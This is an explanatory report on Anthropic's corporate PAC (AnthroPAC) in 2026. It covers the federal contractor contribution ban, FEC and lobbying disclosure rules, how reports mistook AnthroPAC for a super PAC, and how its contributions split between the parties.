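The FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024) treats a company as a contractor if it has, or is bidding for, a contract with a federal agency and the work is paid for with money appropriated by Congress. The contract must be with the federal government itself, so if an agency bought access to Claude from another company, that sale alone wouldn't make Anthropic a contractor.

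The ban starts when the agency requests proposals or when negotiations begin, whichever comes first. It ends when the company finishes the work or the negotiations end, whichever comes later. A company therefore can't fund a super PAC in the weeks before it signs a contract.

Contractors also can't make the independent expenditures that *Citizens United* opened to other companies.

A contractor would gain little by founding a super PAC without funding its ads. It couldn't pay the committee's lawyers or staff, because paying a super PAC's overhead counts as a contribution under the FEC's Club for Growth opinion. The contractor's employees could found the committee themselves, because the ban on contractor contributions doesn't apply to the personal money of employees, officers or stockholders. Amodei's gift was therefore legal whether or not Anthropic was a contractor.

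Congress made the main exception in 1974, for connected PACs. While Anthropic was a contractor, a connected PAC was the only kind of federal PAC it could sponsor with its own money.

In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), the appeals court unanimously upheld the ban against a challenge by individuals who had contracts with federal agencies and wanted to make political contributions. It reasoned that the ban helps prevent officials from trading contracts for contributions and helps ensure that contracts go to the best bidder rather than the most generous donor.

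The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to decide whether the ban could apply to super PACs. A contractor could try the argument that won the SpeechNow case, but the FEC doesn't accept it for contractors. The government could also cite the court's concern about fair contracting, a reason it didn't have against SpeechNow. An official may favor a company that paid for helpful ads even if nobody made a deal.

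The penalties have been small. According to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*, the FEC first enforced the ban on contractors' gifts to super PACs in 2017. It fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for a $200,000 gift. In October 2026 the agency could not have opened an investigation, which takes four votes, because four of its six seats were vacant, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026).

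Months before Anthropic's first gift, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that Anthropic could get around the ban by giving to a nonprofit, which could then fund a super PAC. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Examiner that earmarking the money for the super PAC would still be illegal, but that the FEC tends to ignore such indirect violations.

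The restriction on Anthropic's gifts addresses this problem. The American Bar Association's *The six top compliance mistakes by corporations in an election year* (2026) advises contractors that give to 501(c)(4) groups to make sure their donations don't indirectly violate the ban, and a written rule against election spending is an obvious way to do that.

That doesn't prove the ban was Anthropic's reason. The company disclosed the restriction after a question about contractor law, but it has publicly mentioned only the group's educational and policy mission. The July wording is also stricter than the ban requires, because federal law lets contractors give money in state and local elections.

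### Was Anthropic a contractor in 2026?

Anthropic was almost certainly a contractor when it made its first gift to Public First Action. The Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was still using its models in February 2026.

Later that month, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump barred the company from all government business. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, an analysis by the law firm Taft, mentions a six-month wind-down, which would have lasted until late August. NOTUS reported after the ban that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's AI for operations such as the war with Iran.

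Anthropic made its second gift in July, during that period. A company still finishing work under a federal contract is still a contractor, so Anthropic was probably one in July too. It was probably also one in April, when it registered AnthroPAC.

The answer is less clear by the November election, partly because courts disagreed about the government's actions. In August a judge stopped the administration from enforcing its rules against Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. A month later an appeals court backed the Defense Department's decision to remove the company from its supply chain, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports.

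Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic was a contractor. A court can stop the government from blacklisting a company without making any agency buy from it. And even if Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, the ban would still apply if it had a contract with another agency or was negotiating one. If it had no federal contracts and wasn't negotiating any, it could legally give treasury money to a super PAC and set up its own alongside AnthroPAC.

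### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future has a super PAC at the top of its network instead of a nonprofit. The super PAC takes large gifts directly, so the public can see who its donors are. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. The super PAC passes money to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

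One of Brockman's gifts was about 60 times the total AnthroPAC has raised. A super PAC can lose millions of dollars if one such donor backs out, while AnthroPAC would lose at most $5,000 a year. Brockman canceled a second $25 million donation, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

Leading the Future says it raised $125 million, but it spent much less than that on the midterms and had just over $20 million left afterward. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses a different tracker and gives a figure of $72.3 million.

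The two networks' biggest fight was over Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. During the same months, AnthroPAC was giving small sums to dozens of candidates.

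Meta uses both legal forms at issue in this dispute. It has an ordinary corporate PAC, as the Washington Examiner noted when Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, and it has put company money into super PACs.

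## What AnthroPAC must disclose, and how reports got its form wrong

Connected PACs and super PACs follow almost the same disclosure rules. Both register with the FEC on Form 1, report their receipts and spending on Form 3X, and must name anyone who gives them more than $200 in a calendar year. Undisclosed donors are mainly those who give to 501(c)(4) nonprofits, including nonprofits that then fund super PACs.

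### The filing calendar

AnthroPAC has to update its Form 1 within 10 days if, for example, Allison Rossi stops being treasurer or Anthropic changes its corporate name.

AnthroPAC's main continuing duty is to file Form 3X, the Report of Receipts and Disbursements. A PAC can file it quarterly or monthly, and the copy that Public First filed in July 2026 lists the due dates for both schedules. In an election year, quarterly reports are due on 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and monthly reports are due on the 20th of each month from February to October. Both schedules also include reports just before and after the general election and a year-end report due on 31 January.

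The pre-election report covers everything up to the 20th day before the vote, which in 2026 was 14 October, so Transformer's totals for AnthroPAC stop on that date. The post-election report was due on 3 December and covers the period to 23 November. It should show whether AnthroPAC used the higher limit on gifts to candidates that became available in October.

AnthroPAC probably files quarterly. On 16 October, the day after the quarterly deadline, a South Korean newspaper article by 김 (2026), *앤스로픽 직원, 3분기 25만달러 기부…공화 50.6%·민주 49.4%*, put AnthroPAC's donations for the third quarter at more than $250,000. A monthly filer would have reported its July and August gifts weeks earlier, and its September report wasn't due until 20 October. AnthroPAC could have filed a monthly report early, but then it would be odd for the newspaper to give a total for the whole quarter. The monthly installments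 on AnthroPAC's donor list don't settle the question, because a quarterly report can list each month's gift separately. Line 4 of any Form 3X from AnthroPAC would show which schedule it follows.

The choice will matter more in 2027. In a year without a general election, a quarterly filer reports only twice, at the end of July and the following January. If AnthroPAC is on that schedule and gives to a senator in January 2027, its report won't show the gift until July, but the senator's campaign would have to report it by 15 April.

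| Filing | Who files | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | AnthroPAC | Within 10 days of setup or any change | Type of committee, connected organization, treasurer, bank |
| Form 3X | AnthroPAC | Quarterly or monthly, plus election reports | Donors above $200, gifts to candidates and committees, cash |
| 24- and 48-hour reports | AnthroPAC, if it buys enough advertising | Within one or two days | Independent expenditures |
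| LD-2 | Anthropic | Quarterly | Lobbying costs, issues and lobbyists |
| LD-203 | Anthropic and each of its lobbyists | 30 July and 30 January | Political gifts, including those of PACs they control |

### Reading a Form 3X

The summary page works like a bank statement. Public First began April with $445,842, took in $3,410,150, spent $3,362,442 and ended June with $493,550.

Each named donor's entry lists an address, an employer, an occupation, the date and amount of the gift, and the donor's total for the year so far. That total can reveal gifts too small to list. Public First's entry for Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic employee, shows a gift of $999,900 and a year-to-date total of $1 million. Lofgren had therefore given $100 earlier, probably in the first quarter, which was too little to require naming him.

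AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by mid-October. Transformer attributes $360,074 of that to named Anthropic employees, which leaves $43,863, or 11%. If the remainder all came from people who gave too little to be named, there were at least 220 of them. Some of it may instead have come from employees' relatives, or from employees listed under another employer. Transformer relies on the employer given in the filing and warns that filers occasionally get it wrong.

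The threshold doesn't apply to the PAC's own contributions, so AnthroPAC has to list every gift to a candidate or another committee. Each entry also has boxes for the election the money is meant for, which could explain one of the two puzzles in AnthroPAC's giving. If its reports assign the $7,500 it gave James Risch to more than one election, the gifts may have been within the limits.

Contributions should also appear in the recipients' reports, because campaigns must name every PAC that gives to them. Risch's campaign and FONGRESS PAC should each have reported what they received. If AnthroPAC reported two payments of $3,500 to FONGRESS PAC and FONGRESS PAC reported only one, a lost check would be a likely explanation.

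Independent expenditures have shorter reporting deadlines. A committee that spends $10,000 or more on ads for or against a candidate generally has to report the spending within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These rules cover AnthroPAC as well as super PACs.

### What Anthropic's lobbying adds

AnthroPAC's status as a lobbyist/registrant PAC doesn't require it to file an extra report, because disclosing bundled contributions is the recipient's job.

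Anthropic is registered to lobby, so it must also file a quarterly report on its lobbying. It reported $1.56 million for January to March 2026, almost four times what AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October.

Anthropic must also file a contribution report, Form LD-203, with Congress twice a year. The report covers gifts of $200 or more from the company or a PAC it controls to federal candidates, officeholders, leadership PACs and party committees. AnthroPAC's $15,000 to the House Republicans' campaign committee on 29 June therefore belongs in Anthropic's report for the first half of 2026. The report for the second half is due on 30 January 2027.

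LD-203 also covers some payments that don't appear in FEC reports. If Anthropic used treasury money to pay for a dinner honoring a senator, or gave money to a charity the senator had founded, it would need to report the payment on LD-203.

Each lobbyist files a separate LD-203, which must name any political committee the lobbyist controls. If one of Anthropic's registered lobbyists controls AnthroPAC's giving, that person's report could reveal it.

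### Super PACs name their donors too

The public knows about Dario Amodei's $1 million gift because Public First had to report it. The main drawback was that the report came after the New York primary, the Public First network's biggest race. Amodei gave the money on 4 May, and Public First filed the report at 11:10 p.m. on 15 July, the day it was due. Baeza Garcia (2026) covered the gift the next day in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

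A gift to AnthroPAC in early May would have faced the same delay if the PAC files quarterly.

When a nonprofit funds a super PAC, the nonprofit's own donors can stay hidden even after the super PAC files its reports. Anthropic voluntarily announced its $40 million in gifts to Public First Action, which no FEC report would otherwise have revealed.

Public First's totals for the year so far include $1 million that it didn't count as a contribution, so a reader who looked only at the lines for contributions would miss it. This is probably the money that Public First Action gave Public First in February.

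### What spending reports can hide

Reports of payments to vendors can be less informative than lists of donors. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, the two affiliates of the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, a total of over $10 million. Both corporations were formed on the same day in 2025 and listed mail centers as their official locations.

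The Center alleges that this arrangement hid which companies made the ads and sent messages to voters. A committee generally has to name the company it pays, but not the subcontractors that company hires. That is reasonable for an ordinary ad agency, which may hire a film crew or a sound studio. But if a company exists only to pass money along, the public can see the payment without learning who did the work.

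Birnbaum (2026) reports in Bloomberg that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law. The mail-center addresses aren't strong evidence by themselves, because Anthropic's own lobbying registration also lists what appears to be a private mailbox in San Francisco. It is more suspicious that two new companies with no public presence received nearly all the money.

The missing names also make the rules on coordination harder to enforce. Outsiders can't check whether a super PAC and a campaign shared an ad agency if they don't know which agency made the ad.

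AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates don't have this problem, because the PAC and the candidates both report them. But if AnthroPAC bought ads through a vendor, its reports could be just as uninformative.

### What AnthroPAC's filings leave out

AnthroPAC's reports show who received money but not why. A PAC has to state the purpose of each payment, but the word "contribution" is enough. It doesn't have to publish its criteria for choosing candidates or say who voted for a gift.

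Like Form 1, Form 3X doesn't require a PAC to list its board members. The Hill said it had "learned" of AnthroPAC's bipartisan board and didn't attribute the information to a filing.

The reports also leave out any overhead that Anthropic pays directly. Super PACs disclose more about their overhead. Public First listed $62,442 in operating costs for April to June, including a card-processing fee of $2.30.

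The one exception to the company's privacy is money spent urging its restricted class to vote for or against a candidate. Anthropic would generally have to report that spending to the FEC if it exceeded $2,000. It could spend far more asking the same people to give to AnthroPAC without reporting anything.

### An FEC without a quorum

The FEC could not fully enforce these rules during the final weeks of the 2026 campaign because four of its six seats were vacant. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation, and it fell below that number in spring 2025.

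The filing duties still applied. FEC staff don't need a vote of the commissioners to accept registrations, publish reports or write to committees about apparent mistakes. They could ask AnthroPAC about Risch's $7,500, for example, but the agency couldn't impose a penalty if the answer was unsatisfactory.

The FEC also can't issue advisory opinions without four votes, so AnthroPAC couldn't get the agency's approval in October for an unlimited account for independent expenditures.

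Committees that broke the rules could still face penalties. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a future FEC quorum could act on violations from 2026. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations in the meantime. Someone who files a complaint can also sue the FEC if it doesn't act within 120 days, a period that ended in early September for the complaint about American Mission and Think Big. Lawsuits are slow, though, so one filed then might not have been resolved before the November election.

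### How AnthroPAC gets mistaken for a super PAC

Early stories from The Hill, Bloomberg Government and the Washington Examiner correctly treated AnthroPAC as an ordinary company PAC, not a super PAC. In October, 김 used the ordinary Korean term for a PAC, 정치행동위원회, rather than 슈퍼팩 ("super PAC"). The article's headline was less precise because it credited AnthroPAC's donations to Anthropic's employees, who supply the money, although the PAC chooses who gets it.

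The Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean daily, may have made the error, but the wording and date of its article have not been confirmed, so the article is not good evidence of how common the mistake was.

The most likely cause of these mistakes is confusion with the Public First network. In February, six weeks before AnthroPAC existed, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described "a political action committee backed by Anthropic PBC" that was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores. That committee was a super PAC, the Democratic arm of Public First Action. When Anthropic registered its own PAC in April, some readers and reporters may have assumed it was the same PAC or the same kind of PAC.

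Later coverage could have reinforced that impression. An abstract of Birnbaum's May story describes a network of super PACs "funded by Anthropic PBC". It omits the nonprofit that received Anthropic's money and the company's statement that the money couldn't pay for election campaigning. Axios (2026) was more careful in July, identifying Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) "tied to three super PACs" and reporting the restriction.

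Ordinary shorthand may also have contributed to the mistake. Bloomberg Government began its launch story by saying that AnthroPAC would let "the artificial intelligence company" make campaign contributions. That fairly describes a PAC the company controls, and the story later explained that employees would fund it. But someone who read only the opening could have concluded that Anthropic was contributing its own money. If they also knew that super PACs can take company money, they might then have guessed that AnthroPAC was a super PAC.

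AnthropPAC, the unrelated committee with the extra "p", is a less likely cause of the errors because its founder registered it after the first stories about AnthroPAC appeared. Its name could have confused only people who searched the FEC's records later.

Reporters could have noticed other warning signs in AnthropPAC's form besides the lack of a connected organization. It lists the same person as treasurer, record keeper and designated agent, and gives the bank's address as "123 Main Street". The form is dated 1 April, two days before Anthropic filed, so an earlier date doesn't reliably show which committee is real.

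### How to check a committee's form

Anyone can check a committee's legal form in the FEC's public records in a few minutes:

1. Search for the committee by name, then write down its FEC number, which no other committee shares.
2. Open the most recent Form 1, since an amendment may have changed the original.
3. Find the box ticked on line 5, which is 5(e) for a connected PAC, 5(g) for a super PAC and 5(h) for a hybrid PAC.
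4. Read line 6. A company's connected PAC must name the company there.
5. Compare the form with the latest Form 3X. A lawful gift of more than $5,000 from one person in a year rules out a connected PAC, and a lawful gift to a candidate's campaign rules out a super PAC.

The last step requires checking the recipients' names as well as the totals, because Form 3X puts gifts to candidates and gifts to other committees on the same line. Public First reported $3.3 million on that line for April to June, and all of it went to another super PAC.

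A group with no Form 1 may be a nonprofit rather than a PAC. Public First Action is a nonprofit, so a search for its registration could easily lead to the super PAC Public First instead.

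## The bipartisan board and where the money went

Federal law requires a political committee to have a treasurer, and AnthroPAC can't accept or spend money while that post is vacant. The law doesn't require a board, so AnthroPAC could keep making contributions without one. Anthropic chose to have a board and promised that the PAC would support both parties. The PAC's contributions are a better test of that promise than the public information about the board.

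### What the board does

A corporate PAC's board typically sets the criteria for choosing candidates and approves or rejects the gifts staff propose. The board also gives employees some assurance that the company's lobbyists aren't spending their donations entirely as they please.

Microsoft learned in 2021 that PAC donors care who receives their money. Some employees objected that its PAC had supported members of Congress who voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election. CNBC reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the PAC at a staff meeting. Smith conceded that the checks weren't large, but said a company has to write them to be invited to politicians' events and weekend retreats. Microsoft then consulted the employees who funded the PAC and suspended donations to members who had voted against certification for the 2022 election cycle.

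On 15 April 2026, 12 days after registering AnthroPAC, Anthropic advertised for someone to run it. The job ad, *Political Programs Manager* (2026), contains the most detailed public description of the PAC's board. It refers to a "bipartisan Steering Committee and Advisory Board", so the "board of directors" in The Hill's launch story may be two bodies.

The ad also describes how the manager works with the heads of Anthropic's government relations team to identify races and candidates for AnthroPAC to support. A longer version, Anthropic's *Political Programs Manager*, adds that the manager gives the Steering Committee recommendations for contributions. The committee presumably makes the final decision. The Advisory Board receives regular reports, but its other duties are unclear.

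The company's lobbying side therefore draws up the list before the Steering Committee sees it. This is lawful, since a company may control its PAC completely. But a committee that only approves or rejects a list has less influence than one that writes its own.

Neither version names any members or explains what makes the two bodies bipartisan, so even a committee with nine Democrats and one Republican could use the label. The only stated criteria for choosing candidates are that they come from both parties and are "aligned with Anthropic's policy objectives". At launch, the Washington Examiner described the policy criterion as alignment with Anthropic's interests in shaping federal AI policy.

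Anthropic offered the manager a salary of $230,000, more than AnthroPAC gave to all its candidates combined. The job covers more than the PAC, so only part of that salary would count as AnthroPAC's overhead, but it gives some idea of the costs a company can pay for its PAC without reporting them.

The manager would also handle Anthropic's corporate political gifts and its dealings with outside political groups. The same person could discuss an AnthroPAC contribution with a senator's campaign and also talk to an advocacy group that runs ads. Anthropic would need to be careful about what information the manager passed between them, because an ad based on a campaign's private plans can raise questions under the coordination rules.

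### The dispute over Anthropic's politics

When AnthroPAC launched, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who doubted it would be bipartisan. Critics widely cited $200 million in political donations linked to Anthropic, 99.8% of it to Democrats. That figure is a misleading measure of employees' donations because it includes those of founders and board members, some of whom are very rich.

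The total gets so large because it includes gifts from investors and board members. An earlier version of the claim, the Washington Examiner's 2025 *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, openly counted both groups along with the chief executive. The largest gift it itemized was $38 million from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor and Facebook co-founder, to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings had given more than $20 million to Democrats before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025.

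The article also included Sam Bankman-Fried, who invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and had given $5.6 million to support Joe Biden's 2020 campaign. Dario Amodei had given more than $214,000 to Democrats, about 0.1% of the $174 million. The article doesn't mention a donation by any other employee.

These sums reveal little about a PAC that can accept only $5,000 a year from any one person.

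Breitbart, a conservative news site, later put employees' own donations since the 2020 election cycle at $998,000, with 82% going to Democrats. The total is about 0.5% of the $200 million. Republicans did not necessarily get the other 18%, because some donations go to groups that aren't tied to a party.

Employees' giving is therefore much smaller and somewhat less one-sided than the popular figure suggests, but it still leans heavily Democratic, as the skeptics said. They wrongly assumed, however, that the PAC would give the way its donors do.

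Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, is the clearest exception among the company's leaders. He gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, which is more than AnthroPAC gave to candidates of both parties combined. Transformer's total of $4.15 million in super PAC donations from Anthropic employees doesn't include this gift, because its tracker covers only groups involved in AI politics.

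*Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) also reports $5,300 given to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. This money doesn't appear in FEC records because they don't cover state races.

Brown only recently began giving to Republicans. Shultz found just three earlier federal donations: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democrat in Virginia in 2021 and $2,900 to a Democrat in Oregon in 2022. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, the month AnthroPAC registered and during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Shultz considers this a conveniently timed rebranding. The timing is consistent with that view, but the records would look the same if the change of mind were sincere.

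### What AnthroPAC raised

AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 when Transformer wrote about it in late May 2026. By 14 October, the PAC had raised $403,937 and spent $321,669, or 80% of that total.

AnthroPAC appears to file monthly, because Transformer had a total in May and a quarterly filer's first report wasn't due until 15 July. Transformer's donor list also links the five gifts from each person giving $416 a month to five separate filings. This is stronger evidence than the South Korean article about third-quarter donations, which had suggested a quarterly schedule. If AnthroPAC keeps filing monthly, the public will see its 2027 gifts within weeks instead of months.

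A monthly report due on 20 May would cover April, so AnthroPAC probably raised all $119,019 in its first four weeks. That is 29% of what it had raised by mid-October.

The schedule also means AnthroPAC may well have fewer than the 220 unnamed small donors its totals suggest. The latest monthly report due by 17 October ran only to the end of August, so much of the $43,863 that Transformer doesn't attribute to named employees probably came in during the next six weeks, some of it from donors already on the list.

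Most of the named donors work on Anthropic's technical staff. At least 12 list public policy as their occupation, and they gave about $27,000 together, or 8% of the total from named donors. If the ad describes the process accurately, engineers and researchers provide most of the money, while government relations staff propose who gets it.

### How the parties split it

Transformer lists $198,250 in gifts from AnthroPAC to 81 candidates. Republicans received 52% of that money, slightly more than Democrats. The PAC gave another $123,500 to parties and other committees, some of which have an obvious party affiliation.

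| Recipients | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $104,000 to 43 people | $94,250 to 38 people |
| House and Senate campaign committees | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Other committees with a clear party | $15,500 | $25,000 |
| Total | $149,500 | $149,250 |

The Democratic committees in the third row include the fundraising arms of the Black and Hispanic caucuses in Congress. The Republican ones include the House Conservatives Fund and two committees linked to individual House members.

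The totals differ by only $250, partly by chance. The table leaves out $23,000 for eight committees whose names don't clearly indicate a party. Republicans got 54% of AnthroPAC's money if all of that went to Republican committees, and 46% if it all went to Democratic ones. The Republican total also counts both payments to FONGRESS PAC, one of which may be a duplicate.

Even at those extremes, the split is nearly equal, far from the 82% or 99.8% that went to Democrats in the figures above, so AnthroPAC kept the promise to support both parties.

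Democrats got more of the large checks. Of the 25 candidates who received $3,500, 15 were Democrats, while 16 of the 22 who received $2,500 were Republicans.

The earliest dated gifts also went to both parties. On 29 June, AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to the House Republicans' campaign committee and $20,000 to four Democratic groups. It gave to both parties' Senate committees on 6 August. The House Democrats' committee didn't get its $15,000 until 25 September, almost three months after the House Republicans' committee.

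The even split doesn't show that AnthroPAC is indifferent between the parties, because an ordinary business PAC might have given Republicans a larger share in 2026, when they controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. It also doesn't show that every recipient agrees with Anthropic on AI. Amodei opposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the House passed the budget bill that contained it with only Republican votes. Almost every House Republican voted for the bill, including those AnthroPAC later supported, so voting for it clearly didn't rule out AnthroPAC's support. The bill also covered taxes, health care and much else, so a vote for it is weak evidence of a member's views on AI.

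### Gifts to people with power

AnthroPAC gave almost exclusively to sitting members of Congress. The one uncertain recipient is Mike Rogers, because two Republicans share that name: an Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee and a candidate who ran for the Senate in Michigan. The recipient was probably the congressman, since everyone else on the list of recipients was already in Congress.

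Many of the recipients also held senior posts. The table uses the posts they held in early 2025, at the start of that Congress, and leaves out Rogers. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would double-count them.

| Group | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs and senior minority members of relevant committees | 14 | $41,000 |
| Members of party leadership | 12 | $31,500 |
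| Either of the above | 24 | $67,500 |
| Senators not up for election in 2026 | 18 | $55,000 |

The committees in the first row deal with technology, defense, intelligence, foreign affairs or federal spending. AnthroPAC gave to the top Republican and the top Democrat on several of them, including Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone of House Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation, and Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks of House Foreign Affairs, which oversees export controls. Anthropic has lobbied for controls on AI chips, so it has a clear interest in the Foreign Affairs Committee's work.

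Party leaders on the list include Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader; Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat; and Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican.

Together the two groups make up 30% of the candidates and received 34% of the money, so AnthroPAC favored senior members only slightly in the size of its checks. Some got very little, such as Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee and received $1,000.

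Some recipients appear to have influence over AI policy beyond any formal post they hold. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024, and each received $3,500. Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds helped found the Senate's AI caucus. Heinrich received $3,500 and Rounds received $1,500.

AnthroPAC gave nothing to the campaigns of two obvious recipients, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee. Both committees matter for AI, and AnthroPAC gave to the senior Democrat on each, Maria Cantwell and Zoe Lofgren. Cruz was a leading supporter of the moratorium on state AI laws, which might explain why he got no money, though AnthroPAC gave to other Republicans who had voted for the moratorium.

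The 18 senators in the last row are the strongest evidence of AnthroPAC's aims. They received 28% of the money it gave to candidates, but none of them was on the ballot in 2026. Adam Schiff, for example, won a full term in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030. Sending him $3,500 in autumn 2026 makes more sense for a PAC that wanted a good relationship with him than for one that mainly wanted to change who won the midterms.

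### Whom employees supported themselves

Anthropic employees who gave directly to campaigns chose almost entirely different candidates from AnthroPAC's. Transformer lists seven candidates who received a total of $780,162 from employees, almost four times what AnthroPAC gave to its 81 candidates. None of the seven appears on AnthroPAC's list.

| Candidate | Seat sought | Employees' gifts |
|---|---|---|
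| Alex Bores | House, New York | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener | House, California | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel | House, Colorado | $191,863 |
| Mallory McMorrow | Senate, Michigan | $63,000 |
| Abdul El-Sayed | Senate, Michigan | $28,600 |
| Valerie Foushee | House, North Carolina | $17,500 |
| Colin Allred | Texas | $14,000 |

All seven are Democrats, and only Foushee was already in Congress. The first three, who received 84% of the money, were state legislators. The tracker covers races connected to AI politics, so employees may have given to other candidates, including Republicans, who aren't in the table.

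Bores and Wiener attracted money because of their work on AI legislation. Wiener led the effort to pass California's SB 53, which is similar to the RAISE Act, Bores's AI safety law in New York. Transformer reports that other states have used the two laws as models. It also found public posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, urging readers to support candidates like them.

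Transformer connects this giving partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money where it will do the most good, and partly to very high pay at AI companies. By the end of March 2026, the median Anthropic donor had given $6,500 directly to campaigns, and three people had given more than $50,000 each. Anthropic responded that employees make such donations "as private citizens".

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker backed largely by Moskovitz, and people who work there also gave to Bores and Wiener. The gifts are listed in FEC filings that anyone can check, so this connection is more relevant to Transformer's enthusiasm about direct giving than to its numbers.

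Staff and leadership differ in the same way at OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two super PAC networks, one of which opposed Bores. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that two OpenAI employees gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supported Bores.

Timing may explain why AnthroPAC never supported Bores. He lost a June primary, and AnthroPAC's first dated contributions are from 29 June. With a limit of $3,500, the PAC also had little reason to contribute.

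A gift to Bores could have caused other problems. AnthroPAC was trying to build relationships with Republicans while Anthropic was fighting the Trump administration, and an industry super PAC was running a multimillion-dollar campaign against Bores. A lobbyist might reasonably have preferred to leave that race to employees.

The two kinds of giving could have worked against each other. McMorrow and El-Sayed ran for the same Michigan Senate seat as the Republican Mike Rogers. If AnthroPAC's $2,500 went to him and not to the Alabama congressman of the same name, it supported a rival of two candidates the PAC's donors had backed.

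Many donors seem to accept the difference. One AI researcher gave $42,000 to six Democrats in the table and the $5,000 maximum to AnthroPAC, which in effect sent roughly half of it to Republicans. That makes sense if the researcher wanted the direct gifts to help elect allies and the PAC gift to keep Anthropic on good terms with whoever won.

### What research says about corporate PACs

Political scientists often divide PACs into those that try to change who wins and those that seek access to whoever is in office. AnthroPAC looks like the second kind. Research suggests donations can help people get meetings with officials, but has found little sign that companies profit when the candidates they support win.

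The best evidence on meetings is an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices were told that the visitors were donors and which were told only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors.

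Because the assignment was random, the difference is hard to explain except by the visitors' status as donors. This suggests that a donor doesn't need to give millions to get attention, which is encouraging for a small PAC. It also makes AnthroPAC's modest checks to 81 people a more sensible strategy than concentrating the money on a few.

Unlike those visitors, Anthropic had seven registered lobbyists in early 2026 and makes a product that Congress was already worried about. Most members would probably meet the company anyway, so a $2,500 check may add much less than it did for an unknown constituent. And the experiment measured meetings, not whether anyone changed a vote.

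In *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) tested whether companies benefit financially when candidates they support win. They compared companies that had supported narrow winners with companies that had supported narrow losers. The outcome of a very close election is almost random, so the two groups should be similar in other ways. If companies do benefit, the winners' supporters should then perform better on the stock market.

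The researchers also tracked candidates' changing chances during Senate campaigns, and again found no evidence that companies became more valuable when a candidate they had supported was more likely to win. A measurable gain would be surprising for a PAC whose average gift to a candidate was about $2,450.

This method measures what a company gains when its candidate wins, so it can't measure what AnthroPAC gained from supporting senators who weren't running. It would also miss a benefit shared by a company's competitors. If a meeting helped persuade Congress to pass transparency rules for all AI developers, Anthropic might consider that a success even if the rules didn't raise the company's value.

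The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A donation could get a company a meeting that produces nothing, or one that changes policy without making the company richer. Neither study supports the strong claim that a corporate PAC buys votes. An older review, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, covered about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes. In roughly three out of four, money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the effect donors would want.

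That review also addresses why interest groups give so much less than the law allows if political favors are so valuable, and concludes that contributions don't buy much. Li (2018) offers another explanation in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*. A corporate PAC depends on employees' voluntary donations, and employees with strong party loyalties may give less when the PAC supports the other side. Li found evidence that donors do this. A PAC may therefore give little because it can't raise more, even if larger contributions would be worthwhile.

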